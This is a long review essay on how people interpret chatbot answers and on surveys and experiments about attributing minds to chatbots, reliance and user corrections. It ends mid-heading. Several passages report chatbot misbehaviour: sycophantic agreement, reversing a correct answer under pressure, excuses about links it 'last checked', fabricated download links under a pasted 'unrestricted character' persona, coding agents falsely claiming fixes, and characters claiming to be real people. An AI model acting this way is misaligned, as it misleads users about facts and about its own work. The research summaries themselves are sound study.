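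Imaginative affirmation goes a little further. The user imagines that the chatbot is conscious, perhaps because this makes the conversation more enjoyable, but may believe throughout that it isn't. This is close to Mallory's make-believe. Acceptance, which Peters takes from the philosopher L. J. Cohen, means using a proposition as a premise in reasoning and planning without judging it to be true. Scientists accept Newtonian mechanics in this way for many purposes, though they know that quantum mechanics has replaced it. Someone might likewise decide to treat chatbots as conscious as a precaution.

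Someone with an in-between belief that a chatbot is conscious sincerely says so and takes it to be true, but some of her other responses don't fit that belief. Peters borrows the idea from Eric Schwitzgebel, who describes a person who sincerely says that the races are equal and reasons accordingly, but shows racial bias in a test of quick associations. Similarly, a chatbot user might sincerely say that ChatGPT is conscious but associate it with words like "unaware" in such a test.

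Full belief is stable across situations, and people can't adopt it at will. It need not be foolish, as in Peters's example of a first-time user who knows little about AI, infers consciousness from humanlike conversation and would change her mind if someone showed her evidence against it. He distinguishes her belief from biased belief, which a person protects from contrary evidence, and from two kinds of delusion.

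People with any of the ten attitudes could give the same answer on a questionnaire. According to Peters, studies of whether people attribute consciousness to AI have relied entirely on self-reports, so they could not have detected a mismatch between a participant's answer and their other reactions.

### "ChatGPT thinks the meeting is on Tuesday"

The same problem arises with belief. Suppose an office worker gives ChatGPT a long email thread and asks when the budget meeting is. It answers Tuesday, and she tells a colleague, "ChatGPT thinks the meeting is on Tuesday." The table applies six of Peters's attitudes to her remark.

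| Attitude | Why she says "thinks" | What might give her away |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | She sells an email assistant built on ChatGPT and wants it to sound clever | She drops the word as soon as a customer objects |
| Conformist affirmation | Everyone in her office talks this way | She says "the output is Tuesday" when she is with engineers |
| Imaginative affirmation | She likes to treat ChatGPT as an assistant with opinions | She laughs when the colleague asks whether it really has any |
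| Acceptance | Assuming that it has beliefs helps her guess what it will say next | She keeps using the assumption but won't vouch for it |
| In-between belief | She sincerely holds that it has a view about the meeting | In a test of quick associations, she links ChatGPT with "mindless" |
| Full belief | She holds that it read the emails and formed a view | She is surprised if it plans her week as though the meeting were on Wednesday |

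The last two rows are the only ones in which the speaker thinks ChatGPT has a belief that its answer could express, and in the fifth row she only partly thinks so. The imaginative speaker fits the pretense reading. The speaker who merely accepts that ChatGPT has beliefs may be using the idea to predict what it will say. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* explains that one can predict ChatGPT's reply to a prompt by treating it as a helpful and honest assistant, with the beliefs and goals such an assistant would have. The paper sets out an argument that the success of these predictions is a reason to think the beliefs are real, but a person can find the method useful without drawing that conclusion, and could still take every answer as mere text.

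The ten attitudes also don't quite cover one common use of "thinks". People say "my phone thinks I'm in Leeds" when the map shows the wrong city. They are reporting what the device displays and warning that it may be wrong. The office worker may have said "thinks" for the same reason, so that her colleague would check the date. "Conscious" has no everyday use like this, so a survey about belief could be even harder to interpret than one about consciousness.

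*The Embodied Hijack*, a 2026 paper on how people respond to AI, cites a systematic review which found that users regularly ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems that they acknowledge have none. This would make sense if many people who say a system "thinks" don't fully believe it, and are imagining, predicting what the system will do, or just describing what is on the screen.

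The office worker may fully believe that ChatGPT has a view about the meeting without taking its answer as a claim. A dog owner can be certain from her dog's barking that it thinks there is a squirrel in the tree, but she doesn't suppose that the dog is vouching that one is there. Conversely, a colleague who thinks ChatGPT has no mind may still complain that it told him the wrong day, much as he would hold a railway company to its published timetable without believing that the company has a mind.

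## Experiments comparing beliefs about chatbots with reliance on them

Surveys can measure how much of a mind people see in a chatbot, but not whether this affects how they respond to its answers. To find out, researchers have to measure both in the same people. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tried to change people's ideas about chatbots and then recorded how they used one. Colombatto and colleagues gave a geography quiz with advice to the same 410 Americans who rated ChatGPT's intelligence and consciousness.

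### Three videos about one technology

In November 2024 Chen and colleagues recruited 470 US adults who had no background in computer science and said they knew little about AI. They randomly assigned each participant to watch no video or one of three videos about large language models. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction and account of how models learn from text. In the machine video, the narrator then explained that a model works by predicting the next word, and might continue "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." with "beach" or "waterpark". The tool video covered what models are useful for and how to word a request. In the companion video, the narrator said that talking to a model is "like talking to a close friend who truly cares about you".

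Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities. Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities into three groups whose ratings tended to rise and fall together.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Other two videos or no video |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| "Cognitive" capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| "Emotional" capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
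| "Physiological" capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two groups of ratings by about half a point each. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so participants weren't just repeating what they had heard. But the effect was modest, and even people who had just heard that a model truly cares about them rated its emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. Ratings after the machine and tool videos were about the same as ratings without any video.

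Subtler messages may have no effect. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that described the technology in either human or computational terms, and found no effect on the mental qualities they attributed to it. The choice of metaphor in a news story is much easier to miss than a narrator talking about a close friend.

Chen and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted what language models produce. The companion group, which saw the most mind in these systems, trusted them least, with an average of 4.31. The group that had heard them described as tools trusted them most, with an average of 4.77.

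### What the videos did to reliance

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Each participant answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question appeared beside an answer of about 100 words from "Theta", a chatbot the researchers had invented. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. One stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that Jamaica has completely banned diving there, and then that licensed companies run dives anyway.

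The researchers measured reliance by how often a participant's answer matched Theta's. This is a rough measure, since some participants would have chosen the same answer without help. Overall, 75% of answers matched. The videos made no significant difference, with all four groups between 74% and 77%. Whether Theta contradicted itself mattered much more, as participants agreed with 85% of its consistent answers and 62% of its inconsistent ones.

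The machine video widened this gap. People who watched it agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the inconsistent ones, compared with about 84% and 64% for everyone else, as calculated from the published averages. They had become more suspicious of inconsistent answers, but not of Theta in general. Their caution was of little use in this experiment, because a self-contradictory answer was as likely to be right as a consistent one. Outside the laboratory, though, a contradiction is usually a good reason to doubt an answer.

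The companion video therefore changed what people attributed to language models but had no detectable effect on how much they relied on one. The machine video did change how people relied on a model. It probably didn't do so by convincing them that models lack minds, since it didn't lower what they attributed to the model. More likely, it mattered that the video explained that a model picks each word from several probable ones, which is a reason to expect its text to contradict itself.

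Chen and colleagues also compared individuals and found a weak link between attributing minds to models and relying on them. People who rated models' cognitive capacities one point higher on the seven-point scale had about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta, which is the difference between 75% agreement and about 78%. If the link is causal, the half-point rise from the companion video should have increased agreement by about one and a half percentage points. The companion group did agree about that much more often than the average of the other groups, but each group's figure is uncertain by about five points either way, so the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size.

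### Which attributed states go with taking advice

For the second study, Chen and colleagues cut the list to ten capacities. The five cognitive ones were reasoning, doing computations, knowing things, remembering things and having intelligence. The five "emotional" ones were having free will, having thoughts, having intentions, holding beliefs and being self-aware. None of these is an emotion, but they have that label because people's ratings of them in the first study correlated with their ratings of feelings.

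That second list is useful because it includes believing and intending, which the consciousness surveys left out. Participants rated its five items 2.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.2 for the five cognitive items. They were willing to say that a language model knows things, but mostly unwilling to say it has states like belief and intention. Philosophers usually hold that knowing something requires believing it, so most of these participants probably didn't mean "know" in that sense.

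Colombatto and colleagues used a cleaner measure of reliance. Participants answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each question, they saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's and could then change their own. The labelled answers came from people who had taken the quiz earlier and were right about 62% of the time. These answers conflicted with the participant's first answer on 39% of questions, and participants switched in 58% of those cases.

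The table shows how the ratings in both experiments were related to taking the chatbot's answers.

| What people rated | Experiment | People who gave higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing, reasoning, remembering, computing, intelligence | Chen and colleagues | Agreed with the chatbot more often |
| Beliefs, intentions, thoughts, free will, self-awareness | Chen and colleagues | Showed no detectable difference |
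| Ten capacities related to intelligence | Colombatto and colleagues | Switched to its choice more often |
| Ten capacities related to experience, such as fear and hope | Colombatto and colleagues | Switched slightly less often |
| Conscious experience | Colombatto and colleagues | Switched no more often, and perhaps slightly less |

In the geography quiz, among people who saw little capacity for feeling in ChatGPT, switching rose by about three percentage points for each extra ten points they gave its intelligence on the 100-point scale. The correlation between switching and ratings of consciousness was −0.10, so small that there may be no relationship. But Colombatto and colleagues could rule out the worry that prompted their study, that people who think a chatbot is conscious will defer to it more, because their results were about fifty times more likely if there was no correlation than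 if there was a positive one.

Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious tended to say they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't take more of it. A survey of trust alone would have suggested that seeing consciousness in a chatbot leads people to rely on it.

These links are correlations, and people who are enthusiastic about AI might both rate it highly and follow its advice. But enthusiasm should also have raised their ratings of its feelings and consciousness, and those ratings did not go with more advice-taking. A more serious problem is that most participants rated beliefs, intentions and feelings near the bottom of the scale, and with so little variation a real effect would be hard to detect. The finding that reliance was unrelated to perceived belief and intention is therefore weaker evidence than the finding that it was related to perceived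 intelligence.

### Explanations and labels

In the geography quiz, ChatGPT's advice was just the name of a country, which gives people very little to treat as a speaker's claim. Rebholz, Koop and Hütter (2024), in *Conversational User Interfaces*, tested whether giving reasons helps. They asked 472 university students to estimate quantities such as how many soccer pitches it would take to hold everyone in Germany. The students made an estimate, saw ChatGPT's and then gave a final answer. Some saw an explanation with ChatGPT's number, some could press a button to get one, and others saw only the number.

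Studies of this kind usually report the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance she could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A student who first guesses 2,000 pitches, sees ChatGPT's estimate of 6,000 and settles on 5,000 has moved 3,000 out of a possible 4,000, giving the estimate a weight of 0.75. According to In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, students gave ChatGPT's estimates more weight than their own, whereas people in older studies of advice usually favoured their own judgment. Students gave the estimates even more weight when they received an explanation or could ask for one. They gave the advice less weight when an explanation suggested that it was poor.

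As the claim reading would predict, the students behaved much like a hearer who asks a speaker for reasons and is satisfied by them. But an explanation also lets a reader check a number for herself, as a calculator's intermediate steps do. Pressing a button for more information is also not much like challenging someone. The study did not measure how much of a mind the students attributed to ChatGPT, so it can't show whether those who attributed more were the ones persuaded by its reasons.

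An earlier experiment, reported in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), found no such effect. In it, 118 students answered multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects with advice from a GPT model. A written justification made no significant difference to the weight they gave the advice, and neither did describing the adviser as a human expert rather than an AI chatbot. If students had relied on the advice because they thought somebody was vouching for it, they should have given it more weight under the human label, although a small effect could easily go unnoticed with 118 people.

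In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the label in much larger samples. In their first experiment, 1,003 Americans read recommendations on problems such as global warming and pandemics, written by either ChatGPT or a human expert. They rated the two as equally competent when they didn't know the author, but knowing it lowered ChatGPT's rating to 4.95 out of 7, against 5.47 for the expert. It didn't change how good they thought the text was or whether they would share it. Two further experiments, on personal goals such as saving money, gave the same result.

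This complicates the idea that people rely on a chatbot to the extent that they think it is competent. Participants had a lower opinion of the author but not of the advice, which they could read and judge. In a fourth experiment, they had to choose an adviser for a new problem before seeing any advice, and at most about a third chose the AI. People's opinion of the source's competence seems to matter most when they can't assess the answer, as with the population of Colombia. But the label sometimes affects how they judge the text as well. *Me vs. the machine?* found that people rated ChatGPT's personal advice as better and more authentic than human advice, but that the advantage shrank when they knew the source.

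### What the pattern means for the three readings

The results count most heavily against a strong version of the claim reading, on which people rely on a chatbot because they think it is sincerely telling them what it believes. Chen and colleagues' participants gave language models very low ratings for states such as belief and intention, but their reaction to Theta's contradictions shows that they still used its answers. They must mostly have relied on Theta without any firm idea that it believed what it was stating. The results don't rule out a weaker version, on which a chatbot can make claims without having beliefs, because neither experiment tested it.

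The text reading fits the results more easily. If people treat a chatbot as an instrument, they should care about how well it performs and not about whether it has feelings, which is roughly what both experiments found. The machine video, which comes closest to teaching the text reading, made people warier of inconsistent answers, which are a sign of malfunction in an instrument. But people also stop believing a witness who contradicts himself, so this wariness doesn't show that participants saw Theta as an instrument.

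For factual questions, where the make-believe is prop-oriented, the pretense reading also predicts that people will care about performance and not feelings. It would also explain the companion video results. On this reading, the video invited people to play along, and they did so a little in their ratings, but the game had no bearing on how long food takes to reach the stomach. However, participants who just gave the answers the video seemed to call for would have produced the same results, and nobody asked them whether they meant their ratings literally.

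### Competence, honesty and motive

Advice-taking tracked perceived competence in both experiments, but honesty has little chance to matter in a quiz. Someone on a pub quiz team wonders whether her teammate knows the population of Colombia, not whether he is lying about it. She takes his answer as a sincere claim, and her reliance on him still depends entirely on his competence. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants could take advice from another person or a computer algorithm, and their choices were in line with how confident people generally took such advisers to be. A link between competence and reliance is therefore not evidence that people have stopped treating the adviser as a speaker.

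Honesty matters more when an adviser might have an ulterior motive. According to research cited in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, trust in other people depends more on whether they seem to mean well than on how able they are. The finding in the paper's title suggests that apparent goodwill also affects trust in machines. *Can users trust AI doctors?* likewise treats a medical chatbot's perceived honesty and perceived ability as separate reasons a patient might follow its advice.

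Trust in a chatbot's performance and trust in its morals can be hard to separate in practice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared chatbots that took the user's side in personal conflicts with chatbots that didn't. Taking the user's side raised trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.29 points and trust in its morals by 0.31.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied a decision with no correct answer. Participants had a chance to win £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT or another participant, while others got no advice. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, at 5.64 against 4.35 out of 7. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT,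 £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences could be due to chance.

Participants got little advice to follow, so this may not be another case of people saying they trust a chatbot but not acting on that trust. ChatGPT endorsed what the participant already had in mind in 87% of conversations, and when it did suggest an amount, the amount was about the same as what the human advisers suggested. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a clearer split, in which a warning changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but not the effect it had on them.

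Maier and colleagues' trust score can't separate honesty from competence, because it averages ratings of both with ratings of loyalty and effort. Their ratings of how rational and how manipulative an adviser seemed come closer. For human advisers, these two ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.04), as one would expect if people judge ability and intentions separately. For ChatGPT the correlation was −0.40, so participants who found it less rational also tended to find it more manipulative. They may have judged ChatGPT's overall quality without distinguishing its ability from its intentions. The evidence is thin, because hardly anyone found either kind of adviser manipulative, and over a third of those who talked to a human suspected they were talking to a machine.

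## How users respond to a chatbot that is wrong

Ordinary users can reply to a chatbot's wrong answer, which participants in the quiz experiments could only ignore or accept. These replies may show whether users expect the chatbot to take responsibility for its mistakes. In a master's thesis at Radboud University, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) examined 24 real conversations in which a user noticed an error and pursued it over several messages.

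The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models between April 2023 and April 2024. Users got free access and in return let researchers publish what they typed.

### Finding 24 conversations in a million

Erdal first cut the collection to 97,729 conversations. He kept those in English with at least three messages from each side, and dropped any that contained code or a lot of toxic language. He then searched for user messages that began with a word like "no" or "actually", or had a word like "wrong" in the first sentence. This gave him 13,055 matches. He looked through several hundred and found four conversations in which the user kept pursuing an error. He came across a fifth by chance.

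In all five, the chatbot kept apologising. Erdal therefore searched for conversations in which it had apologised in two consecutive replies. Further filtering left 1,937 sequences, of which he inspected 161 and kept 19.

Roughly 12% of double apologies (19 of 161) involved a user pursuing an error. This isn't the share of users who pursue errors, because the collection could not include users who spotted a mistake and left, or who dropped the matter after one correction. The second search also missed conversations in which the chatbot stuck to its answer. Erdal then picked six of the 24 for close study because they looked promising, and he offers the four practices he found in them as examples, not a complete list.

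### Contradicting, testing, diagnosing and complaining

The simplest practice is to contradict the chatbot. When it told one user that the asteroid Perdix has the number 11195, the user replied, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" Another user, who was writing about a Canadian court case on a patient's right to refuse treatment, was blunter. After two short corrections only produced new errors, this user pasted in 175 words from an authoritative source, and the chatbot's next paragraph was right. A third user quoted a hymn but withheld its title. This user answered the chatbot's wrong guesses with "thats not the right song" and then "thats wrong", and gave the title, in capitals, only after the third.

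Erdal sees this withholding as a way to hold the chatbot responsible for not knowing better. It may also have been the quickest way to get another guess, in which case typing "thats wrong" was much like pressing a retry button.

Users also asked questions to which they already had the answer. One asked where ancient Greek texts mention laurels for Olympic athletes, and the chatbot quoted some lines by the travel writer Pausanias with a link to the page. The user followed the link, couldn't find the lines, and asked for the full text of that section, which could be compared with the page. The chatbot produced a longer version of the wrong passage, and the user left without replying. People test witnesses they doubt in this way, but they also test a thermometer by putting it in iced water, so these questions don't show whether users take a chatbot's statements as sincere claims.

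In the third practice, the user proposes an explanation for the error and asks the chatbot to confirm it. The Perdix user asked, "why did you say 11195? did you hallucinate?" When the chatbot denied it, the user answered, "i think you may have hallucinated". Another user wanted to get around an iPad's restrictions, and the chatbot gave a series of download links that didn't work. The user asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" The chatbot replied, "You got me there!" and apologised for misleading the user, who wrote back, "Dick move dude".

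That reply is one of Erdal's two examples of a complaint. In the other, someone who had received three dead links to a page of laptop drivers said, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister."

The user's accusation in the iPad conversation fits the pretense reading at least as well as the claim reading, though it looks like the best evidence that a user took a chatbot for a liar. The user had begun by pasting in instructions for the chatbot to play an unrestricted character with an "edgy personality", who must make up answers when it doesn't know them. From then on the user responded only to that character, and accused it of lying when it had just followed those instructions.

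### Part instrument, part accountable party

Erdal's first conclusion is that some users treat a chatbot as a "socioinstrument", meaning a flawed tool that they still expect to account for its flaws. The laptop owner's complaint refers to a robot that one "has", like an appliance, and then the owner addresses it as "mister". The Perdix user knew that AI systems hallucinate and still asked this one to explain itself. Earlier research found that a family playing with a toy robot switched between treating it as an agent and as an object. Erdal thinks some chatbot users do both at once.

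*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* discusses whether swearing at an AI assistant is any different from swearing at a car that breaks down. For Erdal the difference is that a chatbot always answers, and a user can reasonably expect the answer to be an apology or an excuse. Most of the users he studied, however, gave the chatbot's explanations very little weight. The Perdix user disputed the explanation, asked where the wrong number had come from, and then requested an overview of "Perdix (8758)", supplying the number this time. The chatbot told the laptop owner that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked anything. The laptop owner ignored this and moved on to other subjects. Only the confession about the fake websites, which came from a character in a game, clearly affected what a user did next.

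His second conclusion, about these explanations, builds on *Performance without understanding* (Pütz and Esposito, 2024), which argues that ChatGPT relies on humans to repair trouble in a conversation. In one of the paper's examples, the chatbot wrongly says that 9791 is not a prime number. When the user asks "Are you sure?", it apologises, says that it misspoke and correctly says the number is prime. When the user asks whether it is sure now, it apologises again and goes back to the wrong answer.

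Erdal found that the chatbot's excuses also follow the user's lead, a pattern he calls performative accountability. When the user writing about the court case typed "that is incorrect", the chatbot apologised, agreed and made new mistakes. When the same user later responded to an error by asking for a rewrite without "any mention about family involvement", it rewrote the paragraph but didn't apologise. It made an excuse when told that links were dead, and confessed when accused of fakery. According to Erdal, users can't learn from these replies why an error occurred, because a language model has no memory of why it generated an earlier reply.

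In an experiment described by Scientific American, researchers told one group that a mental health chatbot had no motives, another that it had empathy and a third that it was manipulative, though all three groups used the same program. Most participants had the kind of experience they had been led to expect, and their expectations seem to have influenced what the chatbot wrote.

This makes the later part of a conversation poor evidence of how the user took the chatbot's statements at the start. If a user half-jokingly asks the chatbot whether it faked a link, it may say that it did, which gives her a new reason to be angry. This may happen less often with newer chatbots, since many can search the web and should produce fewer dead links.

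### The habits of conversation

A rival interpretation is that these users may not have thought they were dealing with a speaker at all. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and others ran a series of experiments under the slogan "computers are social actors". According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it and favoured a computer on their own team, even when they explicitly denied that computers warranted such treatment. The researchers concluded that people apply social rules to machines mindlessly. If so, someone might type "did you hallucinate?" out of habit.

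The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had shown in the 1960s that such habits can lead people to find meaning even in random answers. As Erdal recounts, Garfinkel told participants that they were trying out a new form of psychotherapy. They asked yes-or-no questions about sensitive personal matters and reflected aloud on each answer before asking the next. The answers were a random series of yeses and noes, but participants took them as considered replies and often reported that they understood what the therapist had meant. Garfinkel thought they were doing what everyone does in conversation, which is to assume that the other party has reasons and to work out what they are. He didn't consider them deluded, and he took the same view of people who found meaning in the replies of the early chatbot ELIZA.

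The experiment shows that one person can supply all the meaning in a conversation. It doesn't show that people do this without believing that someone is speaking to them, because Garfinkel's participants thought a therapist was answering them. The rival interpretation depends on Nass's experiments with computers for that claim.

### Are people still polite to computers?

People are kinder about an interviewer when he asks about himself than when someone else asks about him. The original politeness experiment, published in 1994, tested whether they treat computers the same way. A desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. It never called itself "I" or claimed to have feelings. Some students then rated its performance on the same computer, and others on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave it an average score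 of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from the others, as if they were being polite to it. But this comparison involved only 20 students.

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference between the two conditions, which both averaged 5.7. *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one attempt to repeat a later version of the experiment. That attempt used robots and also failed.

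Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to machines only while the technology is new to them. Some earlier results fit this, since researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 but not to robots in 2021. However, they also found none to a text chatbot in 2003, when chatbots must still have been new to most people. Another possible explanation Heyselaar mentions is that people used to cloud storage may have assumed the two computers shared their answers, and so been polite on both. The results are consistent with this, because both groups gave scores about as generous as those of the polite group in 1994.

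*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the effect will still hold for chatbots, because they are new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. It also cites a revised theory that people apply habits they learned from using media, rather than those they use with each other. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, which repeated a 2019 study, found that a humanlike tone still gave a chatbot more social presence, though the effects were generally smaller than in the original study.

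Two other studies bear on whether the response is mindless. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI outperformed humans only when the researchers labelled it as human. An automatic response to conversation shouldn't depend on the label. But a label can affect people even if they don't believe it. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that people told such a chatbot more about themselves, although almost all of them knew it wasn't human.

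### How often users object

Users who correct a chatbot may only be trying to get a better answer. Thanks, insults and complaints are better evidence of whether users take its statements as sincere claims, because they do little to improve the next answer.

*WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and used a language model to classify them. About 17% contained negative feedback, such as pointing out an error, and 82% contained no explicit feedback. That leaves about 1% for praise, which is surprisingly little if people automatically treat a chatbot as they would a helpful stranger. But satisfied users often have no reason to write again, so the true level of gratitude may be higher.

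Other researchers have found far more negative feedback by defining it more broadly. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user messages in 109 conversations by hand. In the 34 conversations from WildChat, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback, and praise was again rare. But their definition also includes rewording a request or asking for something the answer left out, such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" A user can type that without regarding the chatbot as answerable for anything. They also found that a language model agreed with their labels on whether a message contained feedback only 42% of the time, so automated counts like the one in *WildReward* may be quite inaccurate.

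When a chatbot fails, most users don't object. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a newer AI model to annotate a large sample of WildChat conversations and identified 29,640 in which the chatbot had failed to do what the user wanted. In 78% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The figure was 55% among those in which the user wrote more than once.

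A user who says nothing after a false answer may have believed it, or may have recognized that it was false and looked elsewhere, as the Pausanias reader did. People interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) described repeating their input, breaking the task into smaller steps or abandoning the chatbot. People respond in these ways to both faulty tools and unhelpful clerks, so the responses don't show whether users took the chatbot's statements as sincere claims.

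Potts and Sudhof found that users were unusually likely to object in conversations about software development, where mistakes are easy to spot. Erdal had excluded conversations containing code. *SWE-chat* (2026) provides some evidence on such conversations, sorting developers' objections to AI coding agents into corrections, rejections and failure reports. In one failure report, the developer answered the agent's claim of a successful fix with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyses 20,574 sessions, records how developers stepped in and how much extra work the problem caused. Neither paper's categories distinguish developers who are redirecting a tool from those who are reproaching someone.

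*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) studied ChatGPT logs and found that frustration was among the strongest signs that a user would not stay engaged. Many of the angry messages are flat contradictions, such as "ur wrong". One user told ChatGPT that the right answer was A, then prepared it for another try: "So imma ask u again after this. dont reply to this".

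## Companion chatbots and the evidence for pretense

People should be most likely to treat a chatbot's words as make-believe on companion and role-play apps, where they talk to it as a friend, a lover or a character from a novel. The argument over whether such users are pretending or deluded is much older than the apps and goes back to ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote as a parody of a style of psychotherapy in which the therapist mostly repeats the patient's words. The program played a therapist called DOCTOR, who did the same with what people typed and asked questions like "how does that make you feel?"

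### Weizenbaum's secretary

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on DOCTOR for months, so she knew it was a computer program. When she tried it, she asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges. Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. He concluded that even a short session with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

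Mallory rejects this diagnosis. He argues that the secretary could rationally imagine that DOCTOR was an intelligent being while believing that it wasn't, though she could not rationally believe both. By his test, she didn't really believe in DOCTOR, because a real belief should bring other beliefs with it. She should also have believed that she was one of the first humans to meet a new form of life, and that it was mainly interested in her relationships. Mallory finds it more plausible that she was typing about private matters and didn't want a colleague watching. On his account, she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

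Mallory admits that, unlike Weizenbaum, he wasn't in the room. His reply is a good answer to the charge of delusion, but a request for privacy is weak evidence of make-believe. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, which is neither a speaker nor a character. In the passage Mallory quotes, nobody asks the secretary how she took DOCTOR's words. DOCTOR also mostly asked questions, so she had few claims to accept or reject.

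### What companion users say about themselves

Some users of modern companion chatbots say outright that they are pretending. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register et al., 2026) collects several examples. A woman called Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT to play a boyfriend named Leo, said, "I don't actually believe he's real", though she added that his effects on her life were real. Another woman compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance novels. Someone who used a chatbot to imitate a dead man said, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him". These are clear statements of the pretense reading, but the paper quotes these people to illustrate a philosophical argument, and they may not be typical.

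In *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) surveyed users more systematically. In early 2023 they questioned 82 regular Replika users, recruited through a Replika forum on Reddit, and 135 people in the US and UK who didn't use the app. The non-users read a short description of the app and imagined having a Replika. Both groups rated the chatbot on several scales from 1 to 7.

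| Average rating (1 to 7) | Replika users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 4.00 | 3.01 |
| Subjective experience | 3.60 | 1.96 |
| Human likeness | 4.33 | 2.99 |
| Agency | 3.61 | 3.91 |

Users rated Replika higher than non-users did on consciousness, experience and human likeness, while the difference in their agency ratings could be due to chance. The users' average rating for consciousness was exactly the midpoint of the scale, which could mean that most of them were unsure, or that firm believers and firm disbelievers balanced each other out. The survey also did not ask whether users meant their ratings literally, and according to Peters, a person can call a chatbot conscious while only imagining that it is.

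Another result fits the pretense reading better. Users who found Replika more humanlike also reported greater benefits to their social lives and self-esteem (a correlation of 0.52), as did those who found it more conscious (0.44). In Guingrich and Graziano's analysis, all four ratings together explained 26% of the variation in these reported benefits. Leaving out consciousness did not change that figure, but leaving out human likeness cut it to 17%. We would expect roughly this pattern if users were enjoying a character, since readers get more from a convincing hero whether or not they think he exists. But the four ratings overlap a good deal and the sample had only 82 people, so the comparison is weak evidence. The study also recruited from a fan forum, so it probably missed people who had tried Replika and given up.

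### Characters who break character

Bell (2026), in *Social Chatbots and Character*, looked at what Character.AI users say when no researcher is asking. From June to August 2024 she read the app's Reddit forum without telling its members. People use the app to chat with characters, most of them created by other users, such as Ada Lovelace, Pip from *Great Expectations* or a pizza delivery guy.

Many posts complain about bad role-play. One user objected to a "pure evil character suddenly growing a conscience" as soon as the user mentioned being sad. Another said that bots "literally forget what character they're RPing [role-playing] as". These users distinguish the character from the bot that plays it, and they blame the bot. Others blame whoever wrote the character, or the company's developers. Bell concludes that users who blame the bot see it as having something like a human mind and will.

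The wording doesn't establish that much, because people also say that a laptop has forgotten their password. The complaints do show that users know they are dealing with a performance, since nobody can complain that a character is played badly without realising that someone or something is playing it. In these posts, however, the bot is outside the story, like an actor. A user who sincerely blames it for its acting has stopped pretending, at least for the moment, but she still isn't treating it as a source of claims, because an actor's lines aren't assertions even when they are performed badly.

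Other posts are harder to reconcile with the pretense reading. Every chat at the time carried the notice "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!", yet users kept asking whether real people were writing the replies. One became convinced that they were when a character broke off a role-play to say "wait what". Another reported that characters would claim to be real people, with an age, a location and an Instagram account, and admitted that they "definitely did maybe" fall for it. This user then sent the same message to the same character from several phones and concluded from the replies that no person was typing them. Other members were impatient with such questions, and one pointed out that the answer was in the notice.

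This user tested the statement "I'm a real person" with several phones, which they would have had no reason to do if they had heard it as just another line in the story. For a while, then, they thought it might be true. But they suspected that a human was typing the replies, so they were mistaken about who was talking, which is different from thinking that a chatbot can make sincere claims. How often this happens is unknown, because Bell concentrated on popular posts, and people who are happily playing along have little reason to write to a forum about it.

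### Affection without qualms

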